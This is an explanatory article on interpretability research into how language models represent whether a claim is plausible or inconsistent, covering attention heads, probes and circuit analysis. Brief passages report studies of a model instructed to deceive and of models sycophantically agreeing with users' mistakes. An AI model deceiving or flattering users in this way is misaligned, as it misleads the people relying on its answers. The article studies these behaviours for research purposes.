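# How language models internally represent whether a claim is plausible or inconsistent

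## What it means for a model to register that a claim does not fit

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record and compare across sentences. Some differences in activations track whether a claim fits, meaning whether it agrees with what the model learned in training and with the text that came before it. Studying these differences is part of interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs.

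Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, presented "The colour of a banana is yellow" and "The colour of a banana is red" as yes-or-no questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. It answered Yes to yellow and No to red. A component that the researchers labelled "plausible properties of things" was active for yellow and inactive for red. Another, labelled "discordant statements", showed the opposite pattern. So changing one word changed the model's internal activity before it produced an answer. It is harder to say what this difference represents, because a claim can fit in several ways.

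### True, likely, possible, consistent

The sentence that says bananas are yellow is true of typical bananas, and the one that says they are red is false, though some varieties do have red skin. Truth depends on the world, and a model's input gives it no direct access to the world.

Training instead teaches the model to predict text, which involves estimating how likely each word is. Likelihood is usually measured by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word. With logarithms to base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. A sentence's surprisal is the sum of the surprisals of its words.

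Likelihood and truth often go together, but they diverge for the color of bananas. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, counted phrases in the Google Books corpus and found "green banana" 332% more often than "yellow banana". People seldom state the obvious, a tendency known as reporting bias. A model that matched those counts exactly would give "yellow banana" about 2.1 bits more surprisal than "green banana".

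Small models seem to inherit the bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked RoBERTa, a model with a few hundred million parameters, for the colour of most bananas, and its top answer was "green". Larger models did much better. For objects with one typical colour, the largest GPT-3 model was right 82.3% of the time after five worked examples, compared with 43.9% for picking the colour that most often precedes the object's name in Google Books. As GPT-3 grew, its answers at first followed the corpus counts more closely, then slightly less closely at the largest size. A model can therefore learn the typical colour from text that mostly leaves it out. The same model should still predict "green banana" in running text, so measuring likelihood is not a substitute for measuring truth.

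Possibility is a third property. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts events into four categories and illustrates them with ways to chill a drink. Using ice is probable, while using snow is improbable, meaning possible but not commonplace. Using fire is impossible because it breaks a law of nature, though one can imagine a world with other laws. Using yesterday is inconceivable because the words don't describe anything that could happen in any world. By the same definitions, a banana whose colour is Tuesday is inconceivable, whereas a red banana is at worst improbable.

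People, at least, do not sort events into these categories by rated likelihood alone. In *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), 149 participants sorted event descriptions into the four categories and reliably told the impossible from the inconceivable. But when people rated the likelihood of the same events from 0 to 100, impossible and inconceivable events both scored near zero, and the ratings did not separate them. The probabilities that language models gave to the descriptions did separate them, so likelihood carries some information about possibility, though the two are different quantities.

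In "Someone painted this banana red. The colour of the banana is red," the claim in the second sentence agrees with the context (the text before it) but conflicts with what bananas are usually like. If the last word were "yellow", the claim would agree with general knowledge but conflict with the context.

| Text | True? | Likely wording? | Possible? | Consistent with the context? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
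| The colour of a banana is yellow. | Yes, of typical bananas | Yes | Yes | No context |
| The colour of a banana is red. | No, of typical bananas | Less so | Yes | No context |
| Someone painted this banana red. The colour of the banana is red. | Yes, if the first sentence is true | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone painted this banana red. The colour of the banana is yellow. | No, if the first sentence is true | Less so | Yes | No |
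| The colour of a banana is Tuesday. | No | Hardly | No, inconceivable | No context |

Plausibility is how well a claim fits general knowledge of the world. An inconsistent claim conflicts with something, and it matters what that is. The red sentence on its own conflicts with the model's learned knowledge, the yellow sentence after the paint conflicts with the context, and "This banana is red all over and not red anywhere" conflicts with itself. Lee (2026) points out in *When Language Describes the Impossible* that a false statement may be internally coherent.

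Neither experiments nor models always separate these. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that internal directions that predict truth also respond to the preceding sentences, sometimes including irrelevant ones.

### The parts of the model

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer language model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 4B, the small open model from Google that Lee studied, has 34 layers and uses vectors of 2,560 numbers.

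*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in a way that much later work has adopted. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result, so at any depth the vector is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Each addition stays in the vector unless a later layer adds its opposite. This is why researchers talk about directions, meaning vectors along which some property of the input varies. If a layer adds a multiple of some fixed vector whenever a claim is implausible, a later layer or a researcher can recover that multiple with simple arithmetic.

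Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. Consider a head at the word "red", and write *x* for the residual stream there and *y* for the residual stream at "banana". The head multiplies *x* by one learned matrix, Q, to get a query, and *y* by another, K, to get a key. The attention score is their dot product:

score = (Q*x*) · (K*y*)

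The head computes such a score for every position up to its own, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Queries and keys determine only where the head takes information from. Two other matrices, V and O, transform that information, so the head adds (weight) × OV*y* from "banana" to the residual stream at "red". Because a model of this kind cannot use information from later positions, it can compare the colour with the fruit only at the colour word or later. Kamath and colleagues traced the banana judgement to heads that attend more strongly when colour and fruit match, and to others that attend more strongly when they clash.

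Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately, using many artificial neurons. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a learned component of the activity that responds to a recognisable kind of input and adds a fixed vector when active.

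To find features, researchers train a second network. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites an activation vector *h* as a sum:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is the fixed vector of one feature, each *f* is how active that feature is on this input, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises activity, so nearly all the *f*s are zero. The autoencoder that Lee applied to Gemma has 16,384 features, and on average about 11 were active on a prompt.

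A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it imitates the model's MLP layers: from what goes into them, it computes what should come out. Researchers can then put it in place of the MLPs and read off how strongly one feature drives another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used this to draw attribution graphs, diagrams of which features contributed to which others on one prompt. The nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the candidate outputs, and error terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. An edge has the weight

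(activity of the source feature) × (strength of its connection to the target)

and the edges coming into a feature add up to its total input. A later feature that a given feature promotes or suppresses is a downstream feature of it.

Attribution graphs leave out much of a model's computation. When a transcoder replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer test model, with no error terms to correct it, the model kept its original top prediction on about half of the prompts. The early graphs also took attention patterns as given, so they showed what a head moved but not why it attended where it did. They therefore missed the key step in the banana example, where the comparison takes place in the attention scores. Kamath and colleagues extended the method to cover this step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight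 on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model.

### Activity, decoding and steering

If a feature is active on the red sentence and inactive on the yellow one, that is evidence of a correlation. A person or another model labels the feature by describing what the texts that activate it have in common, and that description can be wrong or too narrow. Lee found features in Gemma that were most active on contradictions, but used the same 85 prompts to choose the features and to display them. The activity of several features also rose and fell with the overall length of the activation vector, with correlations of up to 0.91. Such a feature could look like a contradiction detector on a small sample without being one.

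A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from the activations. The common linear version is

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *h* is the activation vector, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on examples it was not trained on, the activations contain enough information to decode the property.

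Lee trained such probes to tell coherent statements from contradictions, paradoxes and unresolved puzzles, and always tested them on families of statements absent from the training data. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two classes, was 0.50 (chance) at the input and peaked at 0.79 at layer 18. A probe can learn surface cues instead of the intended property, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains, but classifiers that used only the length or wording of the statement scored at most 0.54. The probe also beat the model's own answers, which scored 0.67 on the same two-way split because Gemma rejected 10 of the 17 coherent statements. The study is small, and Lee wrote every coherent statement in it as a control to accompany a puzzle, so the probe may partly have detected controls rather than coherence.

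Steering goes further by adding, strengthening or weakening a feature or direction while the model runs and observing the output. Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the input to the relevant heads, and the answer to the yellow question changed from Yes to No. This establishes that the features can affect the answer, but not how much they contribute when nobody intervenes. A large enough change can also stop the model from working properly, so careful experimenters check that the output is still well formed.

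### Why decoding is not use

A model with only two activations can illustrate the difference between information that can be decoded and information that the model uses. Suppose the yellow sentence produces *h* = (1, 3) and the red sentence produces *h* = (−1, −3). Either number is enough to tell the sentences apart, but suppose the later layers read only the first, and answer Yes if 3 × *h*₁ is positive and No if it is negative. The yellow sentence scores 3 and the red one −3, so both answers are right.

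Suppose a researcher who knows none of this trains a probe. Training with the usual penalty on large weights puts more weight on the number that varies more, so suppose the result is *w* = (0.5, 1.5) and *b* = 0. For the yellow sentence, *w* · *h* = 0.5 + 4.5 = 5, and the probe gives a probability of 0.993 that the claim fits. For the red sentence, it gives 0.007. The probe classifies both sentences correctly, but it relies mostly on the second number, which the model ignores.

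Interventions bring this out:

- Set the second number of the yellow sentence to zero. The probe drops to 0.62, close to a coin toss, and the model still answers Yes.
- Restore it and change the first number from 1 to −1. The probe still gives 0.98, and the model now answers No.
- Steer the red sentence by adding 3*w* = (1.5, 4.5). The result is (0.5, 1.5) and the model answers Yes. The 4.5 contributed nothing to this. Adding (1.5, 0) would have done the same job.

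The steering result is the most likely to mislead, because it seems to validate the whole probe direction when only a small part of that direction produced the effect.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B while the model, instructed to deceive, judged factual statements True or False. The researchers broke the activations into autoencoder features and ranked them once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, which is far more than chance but still a small minority. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed 6%, and removing random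 features changed 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features moved the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the figures were 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. It changed 86 of 800 answers from True to False and 4 from False to True, so these features seem to push the model towards answering "True" whether or not that is correct.

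Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. In the two-number model, a researcher who erased only the second number would see no change in the answer and might conclude that the model does not use information about whether the colour fits. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes this problem for grammatical information that a model stores twice. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports results from image models that count objects that could lead to either mistake. A probe could decode the count from last-layer activations that no longer affected the answer, while swapping middle-layer activations changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count there.

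Researchers have worried for some time that a model may not use the information a probe decodes from it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a test that removes this information and checks whether the model's behaviour changes, and found that high probe accuracy did not reliably predict a change. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), does not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability.

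Saying that a model registers the misfit in "The colour of a banana is red" raises three questions. The first is which earlier features and attention heads produce the signal. The second is what form the signal takes, including whether it is one direction or several and whether it tracks truth, likelihood, possibility or consistency with the context. The third is which later features and outputs would change if the signal were removed.

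## How attention heads check a claim against what the model knows

Kamath and colleagues found attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that compare the colour word in "The colour of a banana is yellow" directly with "banana". What they called concordance heads attend more strongly when the two go together, and discordance heads attend more strongly when the two clash. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and then compare it with the colour in the sentence, but they saw no clear evidence of this.

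The earlier attribution graphs could not reveal this because Ameisen and colleagues had deliberately fixed the attention weights. Fixing them made the influence of one feature on another linear, so it could be divided exactly into separate contributions. Kamath and colleagues had to break down the attention scores as well to find the heads.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

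As before, let *x* be the residual stream at the colour word and *y* the residual stream at "banana". The attention score, (Q*x*) · (K*y*), needs only one matrix instead of two:

score = *x*ᵀW*y*, where W = QᵀK

W, which researchers usually write as W_QK, belongs to the head and does not depend on the text. A sparse autoencoder rewrites both vectors as sums of features. Let *f*ᵢ be the activity of feature *i* at the colour word, and *g*ⱼ the activity of feature *j* at "banana":

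*x* = *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + *r*

*y* = *b* + Σⱼ *g*ⱼ*d*ⱼ + *s*

The leftovers *r* and *s* are whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Substituting these sums into the score and multiplying out gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *f*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ · (*d*ᵢᵀW*d*ⱼ) + (terms that contain *b*, *r* or *s*)

Each term in the double sum multiplies the activity of a feature at one word by the activity of a feature at the other, and by a number that depends only on the head's weights. That number is positive if the head treats the two features as a match and negative if it treats them as a mismatch. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution. They rank the terms by size and read the labels of the features in the largest ones.

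The terms add up exactly to the score, but if the terms with *r* and *s* are large, the named features explain little of it. Many models rescale the residual stream before computing queries and keys, and the researchers replace that step with a linear approximation that holds for the given prompt. In models with rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, the matrix also depends on how far apart the two words are.

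If each of two words has 50 active features, they form 2,500 feature pairs. A few pairs usually dominate, but seldom just one. In a text about visiting Aunt Mary Sue, Haiku completes a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Some of the heads responsible match "Mary" with a feature for the token after "Mary", and separately match names of aunts or uncles with each other. The cross terms between these pairings contribute little. One head can therefore check for several matches at once and add up the results.

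*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) studies the same matching by computing the score for every pair of features from the weights alone. This gives a list of what a head could respond to, including pairs that may never occur together in text. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, use no autoencoder. They average the products of queries and keys that agree on a chosen property, then subtract the average for queries and keys that disagree on it. The difference is the part of the head's matching that depends on the property. In small heads trained to test the method, it recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the head had enough dimensions for every property. When the head had too few, it represented the properties in overlapping dimensions and the method miscounted. Researchers also have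 to choose the property in advance, so they would have needed to suspect a match between colours and fruits before they could look for one.

### A small example with invented numbers

Real feature vectors have thousands of entries. Suppose instead that they have two, and that

yellow = (1, 0), red = (0, 1), banana = (1, −1)

These numbers and all the others in this example are invented. Suppose also that the concordance head multiplies the ordinary dot product of two features by 0.5, and the discordance head multiplies it by −0.5. (In matrix terms, W is 0.5 times the identity matrix for one head and −0.5 times the identity for the other.) For the concordance head, the pairs come out as

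- yellow with banana: 0.5 × (1 × 1 + 0 × −1) = 0.5
- red with banana: 0.5 × (0 × 1 + 1 × −1) = −0.5

The discordance head has both signs reversed. Suppose the banana feature has an activity of 3 and whichever colour feature is active has an activity of 2. The concordance head's score for the yellow sentence is then 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.

The softmax function computes each word's attention weight from its score relative to the scores of the other words. Suppose each head can attend only to "banana" and one other word, whose score is always 0. If "banana" has a score of 3, its weight is e³ / (e³ + e⁰) ≈ 0.95.

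| Sentence | Concordance score | Concordance attention to "banana" | Discordance score | Discordance attention to "banana" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 3 | 0.95 | −3 | 0.05 |
| red | −3 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.95 |

Suppose a researcher takes the yellow sentence, lowers the activity of yellow from 2 to 1 and raises that of red from 0 to 1. The concordance head's two terms are then 1.5 and −1.5, which cancel, so both heads give "banana" a weight of 0.5. If the researcher lowers yellow to 0 and raises red to 2, the heads behave exactly as they do on the red sentence.

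The example also exposes a gap in the method. QK attribution explains a word's score, but the softmax function makes the word's attention weight depend on the other words' scores too. Adding a third word with a score of 3 in the concordance head lowers the weight on "banana" from 0.95 to 0.49, although nothing about bananas or yellow has changed. Kamath and colleagues compute the terms for every position, so they have the information about the other words, but they still have to look through it by hand.

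In the example, the two heads differ only in the sign of W, and something similar seems to hold in Haiku. The eigenvalues of W describe how the matrix stretches or flips vectors along certain directions. A head tends to give similar vectors a high score when the eigenvalues are positive and a low score when they are negative. Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues skew positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. This evidence comes directly from the model's weights, so it can't be an artefact of how the autoencoder divided up the activity or how somebody labelled the features.

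### From "banana" to Yes or No

The full prompt was "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?", or the same with "red". Kamath and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. In the order in which the model computes them, the steps are:

1. At "banana", features for bananas are active, along with more generic ones for nouns, such as a feature labelled "nouns after descriptors".
2. At the colour word, features for yellow or for red are active.
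3. The pairing of banana with yellow raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads. The pairing of banana with red does the reverse.
4. Whichever heads attend to "banana" read features there and write something new at the colour word. Concordance heads write towards "plausible properties of things", and discordance heads towards "discordant statements".
5. "Plausible properties of things" feeds features labelled "correct answer", which promote Yes. "Discordant statements" feeds features labelled "false statements about equalities", which promote No.

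The fourth step was the puzzling one. When the researchers first traced what drove "plausible properties of things" and "discordant statements", both led back to features at "banana", and the features involved did not differ in any way that would explain opposite verdicts. The difference was in which heads had carried the information. To measure that, the researchers split each connection in the graph into a contribution from each head. For a source feature *s* at "banana" and a target feature *t* at the colour word, a head contributes

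(activity of *s*) × (activity of *t*) × (*d*ₜᵀOV*d*ₛ) × (attention weight)

O and V are the head's output and value matrices. The third factor measures how strongly the head writes in the direction of *t* when given *s*. Concordance heads accounted for the connection in the yellow case and discordance heads in the red case.

The information at "banana" is the same both times, and the verdict depends on which heads read it. Whether a head attends to "banana" at all seems to matter more than what it copies from there, unlike in the usual picture, where attention moves some content, such as a name, from one place to another. Kamath and colleagues do not know exactly which features at "banana" the heads turn into a verdict. The generic noun features are candidates, since a head that reads those could give the same verdict about lemons or fire engines.

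Assigning credit to single heads is difficult because information can pass through a chain of heads in successive layers, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. The researchers avoided this problem by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each connection in the graph crosses only one layer. The drawbacks are that connections through the MLP layers are no longer linear, and a graph that describes one prompt well may not hold for others.

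It is also unclear whether the "plausible properties of things" feature represents truth or typicality. Typical bananas are yellow, and yellow is also the colour people most associate with them, so comparing a prompt about yellow with one about red can't distinguish the two possibilities.

### Changing the heads' inputs and outputs

Kamath and colleagues steered only the query inputs of the concordance and discordance heads, from yellow towards red. The concordance heads then attended less from "yellow" to "banana", and the discordance heads attended more. Moderate steering was enough to change the answer to the yellow question to No.

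The rest of the model could still read the original, yellow version of the residual stream, but the model answered No anyway. This is fairly good evidence that, on this prompt, the heads' comparison can override whatever else the model has computed about the colour.

The researchers also found that amplifying the output of a single concordance or discordance head was enough to reverse the answer, and that amplifying several heads together had a stronger effect. Changing the answer from No to Yes through the concordance heads took more steering than changing it from Yes to No through the discordance heads.

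Kamath and colleagues suggest that a claim has to meet more conditions to count as correct than to count as wrong. Several concordance heads may each check one aspect of it, while a single discordance head can signal that something is definitely wrong. People can similarly reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without working out the product, because the number is far too large and is odd. Other explanations would also fit. The concordance heads may simply write smaller vectors to begin with, or the model may lean towards No on questions of this form.

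These interventions show that the heads can determine the answer. Testing whether the model needs them is harder, because other heads can take over. When the same researchers steered heads in a prompt about an Aunt Sally, they had to change roughly 3 to 10% of all heads to get the effect. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending, a head in a later layer starts.

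Work on open models gives a reason to keep the two questions apart. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied twelve models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. For each head, Pandey measured how much its output differs between true and false statements, and separately how much it differs between prompts in which a user offers a right or a wrong opinion on a trivia question. The top heads on the two lists overlapped heavily, by 40 to 87% depending on the model. Pandey then switched off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. The model agreed with users' mistakes far more often, 81% of the time instead of 28%, but its accuracy at judging plain statements hardly moved, from 69% to 70%. In Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy went from 68.5% to 67.5%. (Qwen3-8B stayed at 50%, which says little, since guessing would do about as well.)

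So heads can carry a strong signal that a statement is false even when the model doesn't need them to judge it false. This doesn't contradict the account of Haiku, because Pandey measured what heads write at the last token of the prompt, whereas the banana comparison happens at the colour word. The heads Pandey found may mostly pass on a result that other heads have already computed.

### Beyond fruit

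Concordance heads respond to arithmetic as well as colours. Kamath and colleagues examined the same heads while Haiku answered a yes-or-no question about whether 18 + 5 = 23. Haiku output "Yes", and it output "No" when the 5 was changed to 6. The concordance heads attended more strongly from "23" to the second number when the sum was right, and the discordance heads did so when it was wrong.

This time, the model had active features at "23" for numbers separated by an interval of 5, and these interacted with the feature for "5" or "6" at the second number. With "5", the interaction raised the concordance scores and lowered the discordance scores, and with "6" it did the opposite. Again, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model first worked out the sum and then compared it with 23. It did some arithmetic, since it has to register that 18 and 23 are 5 apart, but it used that interval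 as a property the second number should match, much as a banana should match yellow.

Another experiment shows how later heads use features for correctness. Haiku correctly answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. "Correct answer" features are active on that option, and certain heads at the end of the prompt tend to attend to wherever these features are active. The researchers could change the model's choice by weakening these features on option B and strengthening them on A or C. The "correct answer" features seem to arise from combining features for "1945, in the context of the end of the war" with features for the end of the war in the question. The error terms hid the details, so this graph does not show whether concordance heads are involved.

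A later study, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), found a head that behaves like a discordance head for places. The researchers wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in the same country when one was in a different country. At the name of the country, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others 98% of the time.

The reason is visible in the head's queries and keys. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average similarity of 0.17. After the head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys, the average is −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. The head reverses the sign of the similarity, as the discordance head does in the invented example, so it picks out the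 foreign city mainly by attending less to the country's own cities.

The same head is much harder to interpret on ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, it put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on an unrelated "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the figure dropped to 0.08. An earlier head had copied features for Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of the "a", and Ivory Coast didn't match those features. When other African countries replaced Ivory Coast, the median was 0.27, so Ivory Coast was an unusually strong case. Many other passages fitted the pattern only loosely or not at all, and the researchers think they have isolated one part of what the head does.

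Luger and colleagues give another example of how a few prompts can mislead. They examined a head that links the two parts of a year such as 1776, which the model receives as "1" followed by "776". Individual cases suggested that the head did this for all years from 1000 to 1999, but when they tried every year, it attended strongly only up to 1986. The same head also links the parts of long words and links one line break to an earlier one. A similar test over hundreds of objects and properties would show which ones the concordance heads work for, and what else those heads do.

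### Consistency heads in worked sums

Kamath and colleagues note that their results agree with an earlier study of open models. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, asked how small models detect mistakes in a worked sum. Their prompts contain a short problem and a solution, and end by asking for a verdict such as "valid" or "invalid". A correct solution might say that 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples. The researchers introduced two kinds of error:

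- an error in the result: 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples
- an error in the answer: 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16 apples

The test prompts came from eight templates, with 6,000 pairs of prompts for each template and each kind of error. Only one prompt in each pair has an error. A model gets credit only if it judges both prompts correctly, so random guessing would score about 25%. Three of the four models detected both kinds of error well, but the general-purpose Qwen model scored about 60%.

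To find the parts responsible, the researchers used a technique called edge attribution patching. The basic idea of patching is to run a model on one prompt, save an activation, and put it into a run on the other prompt. If the output moves towards that of the first prompt, the activation matters. Doing this for every connection between every pair of components would take too long, so edge attribution patching estimates the effect instead:

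change in output ≈ (saved activation − current activation) · (gradient of the output with respect to the activation)

The output here is the difference between the model's scores for "valid" and "invalid". The researchers kept the connections with the largest estimated effects and tested them without the rest. For each model and template, between about 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, reproduced the full model's score difference to within 1%.

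The circuits for the two kinds of error also had much in common. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they shared 49 connections, which on their own recovered about 79% of the score difference for errors in the result and 83% for errors in the answer.

Some heads in these circuits attend differently depending on whether the result and the answer match. Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, and all the numbers here lie between 10 and 19, so they can differ only in the second digit. In a correct solution, one head in layer 12 attends strongly from the second digit of the answer to the second digit of the result. When the result is 16 and the answer is 13, or the reverse, that attention is low. Bertolazzi and colleagues call heads with this pattern consistency heads. They also found heads with the opposite pattern, which attend strongly when the numbers differ.

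Consistency heads resemble concordance and discordance heads, but they compare different things. A concordance head in Haiku compared 23 with the 5 in the sum, so its output carried information about whether the sum was right. A consistency head compares the result with the answer, which tests whether two parts of the text agree and requires no knowledge of addition.

### The errors that get through

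If a model relies on such heads, it should miss an error that appears in both the equation and the conclusion, as in "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples". Bertolazzi and colleagues tested four models on errors like this, and all four did badly at detecting them.

| Model | Error in the result only | Error in the answer only | Same error in both | Layers with the patched consistency heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
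| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% | 12–13 of 28 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% | 13 of 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% | 4–10 of 28 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% | 10–16 of 32 |

The model with special training in mathematics was nearly perfect on the single errors but the worst of the four on the repeated ones. Three of the models scored well below the 25% that guessing would give, because they labelled almost everything valid. Yet when Bertolazzi and colleagues cut the prompt off after the equals sign, as in "5 + 8 =", all four models predicted the right sum every time. The models apparently did not use this ability to check the solution.

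The researchers then tried to control the verdict by changing the heads' attention. In prompts with the repeated error, they replaced the attention of two to six consistency heads with the attention those heads have when only the result is wrong. Accuracy improved substantially in all four models. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen heads. They multiplied the replacement attention by 3.1 to 3.4, which weakens the result slightly, because the heads can determine the verdict when amplified but may have less influence at normal strength.

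Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for circuits only on prompts that the model judged correctly, so those circuits may not explain its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) examined how well such circuits account for a model's errors. One of their tests used a standard task in which GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has to work out which of two people received something. In the main comparison, four published or automatically extracted circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Adding 63 combinations of a head and a position to one of these circuits raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14% to 75%.

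The arithmetic study holds up better against this criticism than most, because a prediction about failures based on its explanation came true. But its circuits come from cases the model got right, so they could be missing components that matter only when the model goes wrong.

### Why the sum arrives too late

The consistency heads sit in the lower and middle layers. To find out when the correct sum becomes available, Bertolazzi and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream at each layer, using prompts with the repeated error. The probes could recover the correct sum reliably only in the higher layers, which also contained most of the circuitry that computes it. The heads therefore compare 16 with 16 before the model has fully worked out that 5 + 8 is 13.

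Phi-3-Mini is a partial exception. It caught more repeated errors than the other models, and the probes did noticeably better in its middle layers than in those of most of the others. With only four models, this could be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect if computing the sum in earlier layers allows a better check.

A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so a head in layer 12 can't use what the model computes in layer 22. A head in layer 23 could make a second check by comparing the answer with the sum that the model computed at an earlier word, but these models seem not to have learned to do that for this task.

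Bertolazzi and colleagues tried to repair the fault in Qwen-2.5-1.5B by taking the residual stream from layer 22 at the first digit of the result and adding it to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on prompts with an error only in the result did not fall much.

The choice of positions probably explains why such a crude change works. When the text contains "16", the model predicts the second digit at the position of the first, so its late layers there should contain the correct prediction, 3. Adding that prediction to the position of the 6 gives the consistency heads something correct to compare with the answer.

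Similar transfers helped the mathematical Qwen model and Phi-3-Mini considerably, but helped Llama less. Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the simplicity of their approach. Llama's encoding of two-digit numbers as single tokens may also contribute. The repair requires a researcher to know in advance which number is in doubt and where the model has computed it, so it is more useful as evidence for the diagnosis than as a way to build better models.

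The four models are small by current standards, and the task is adding two single-digit numbers. Haiku rejected 18 + 6 = 23 by comparing numbers within the sum. Other models may do the same, and they may not have this blind spot.

A model's internal activations can contain signs of an arithmetic error even as the model makes it. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on models adding three-digit numbers. The probes could decode both the answer the model was about to give and the correct one, whether or not the two agreed. Classifiers based on these probes predicted whether the model was right with over 90% accuracy. The researchers improved the model's results on longer calculations by using the classifiers to choose which steps it should redo. As with any probe, the model may not use the information that was decoded.

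### Checking an attempt against a target

As a third example, *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that checks its own attempts at a number puzzle called CountDown. The model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, for instance 20, 14 and 40 to make 28. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters by rewarding it for correct solutions, and it settled into a rigid routine of trying one combination after another and marking each as "this works" or "not 28".

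The researchers expected some heads to attend to the target because it is in the prompt. They found that 33 of 576 heads put at least 10% of their attention on the target when the model had just reached the right number. Nearly all of these heads were in the first two-thirds of the layers. In later layers, the researchers found MLP neurons that promote words such as "success" or "incorrect", and the heads appear to activate these neurons.

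Lee and colleagues then took 300 puzzles that the model had solved and turned off the heads each time it was about to judge an attempt. With all 33 heads off, the model almost never recognised a correct solution and went on trying combinations. Turning off just three heads, all in layer 17, had nearly the same effect. Turning off the neurons that promote "success" made the verdict "this works" less likely, but it was still the most likely one. So the heads matter more than those neurons, which must be only one route from the comparison to the verdict. Ranking the heads in other ways identified other small groups that also disabled the check when turned off, so the three heads are only part of the mechanism, though a critical one.

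Before the Qwen model was trained on puzzles, turning off the larger group of heads also disabled the check, but turning off the three heads had a weaker effect. The training seems to have concentrated a mechanism that already existed. A larger reasoning model, with 14 billion parameters and distilled from DeepSeek-R1, was harder to disrupt. With hundreds of heads turned off, it usually marked a correct solution as wrong at first, but then wrote "Wait", rechecked the sum and accepted it.

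## Which internal directions separate true, likely, possible and coherent statements

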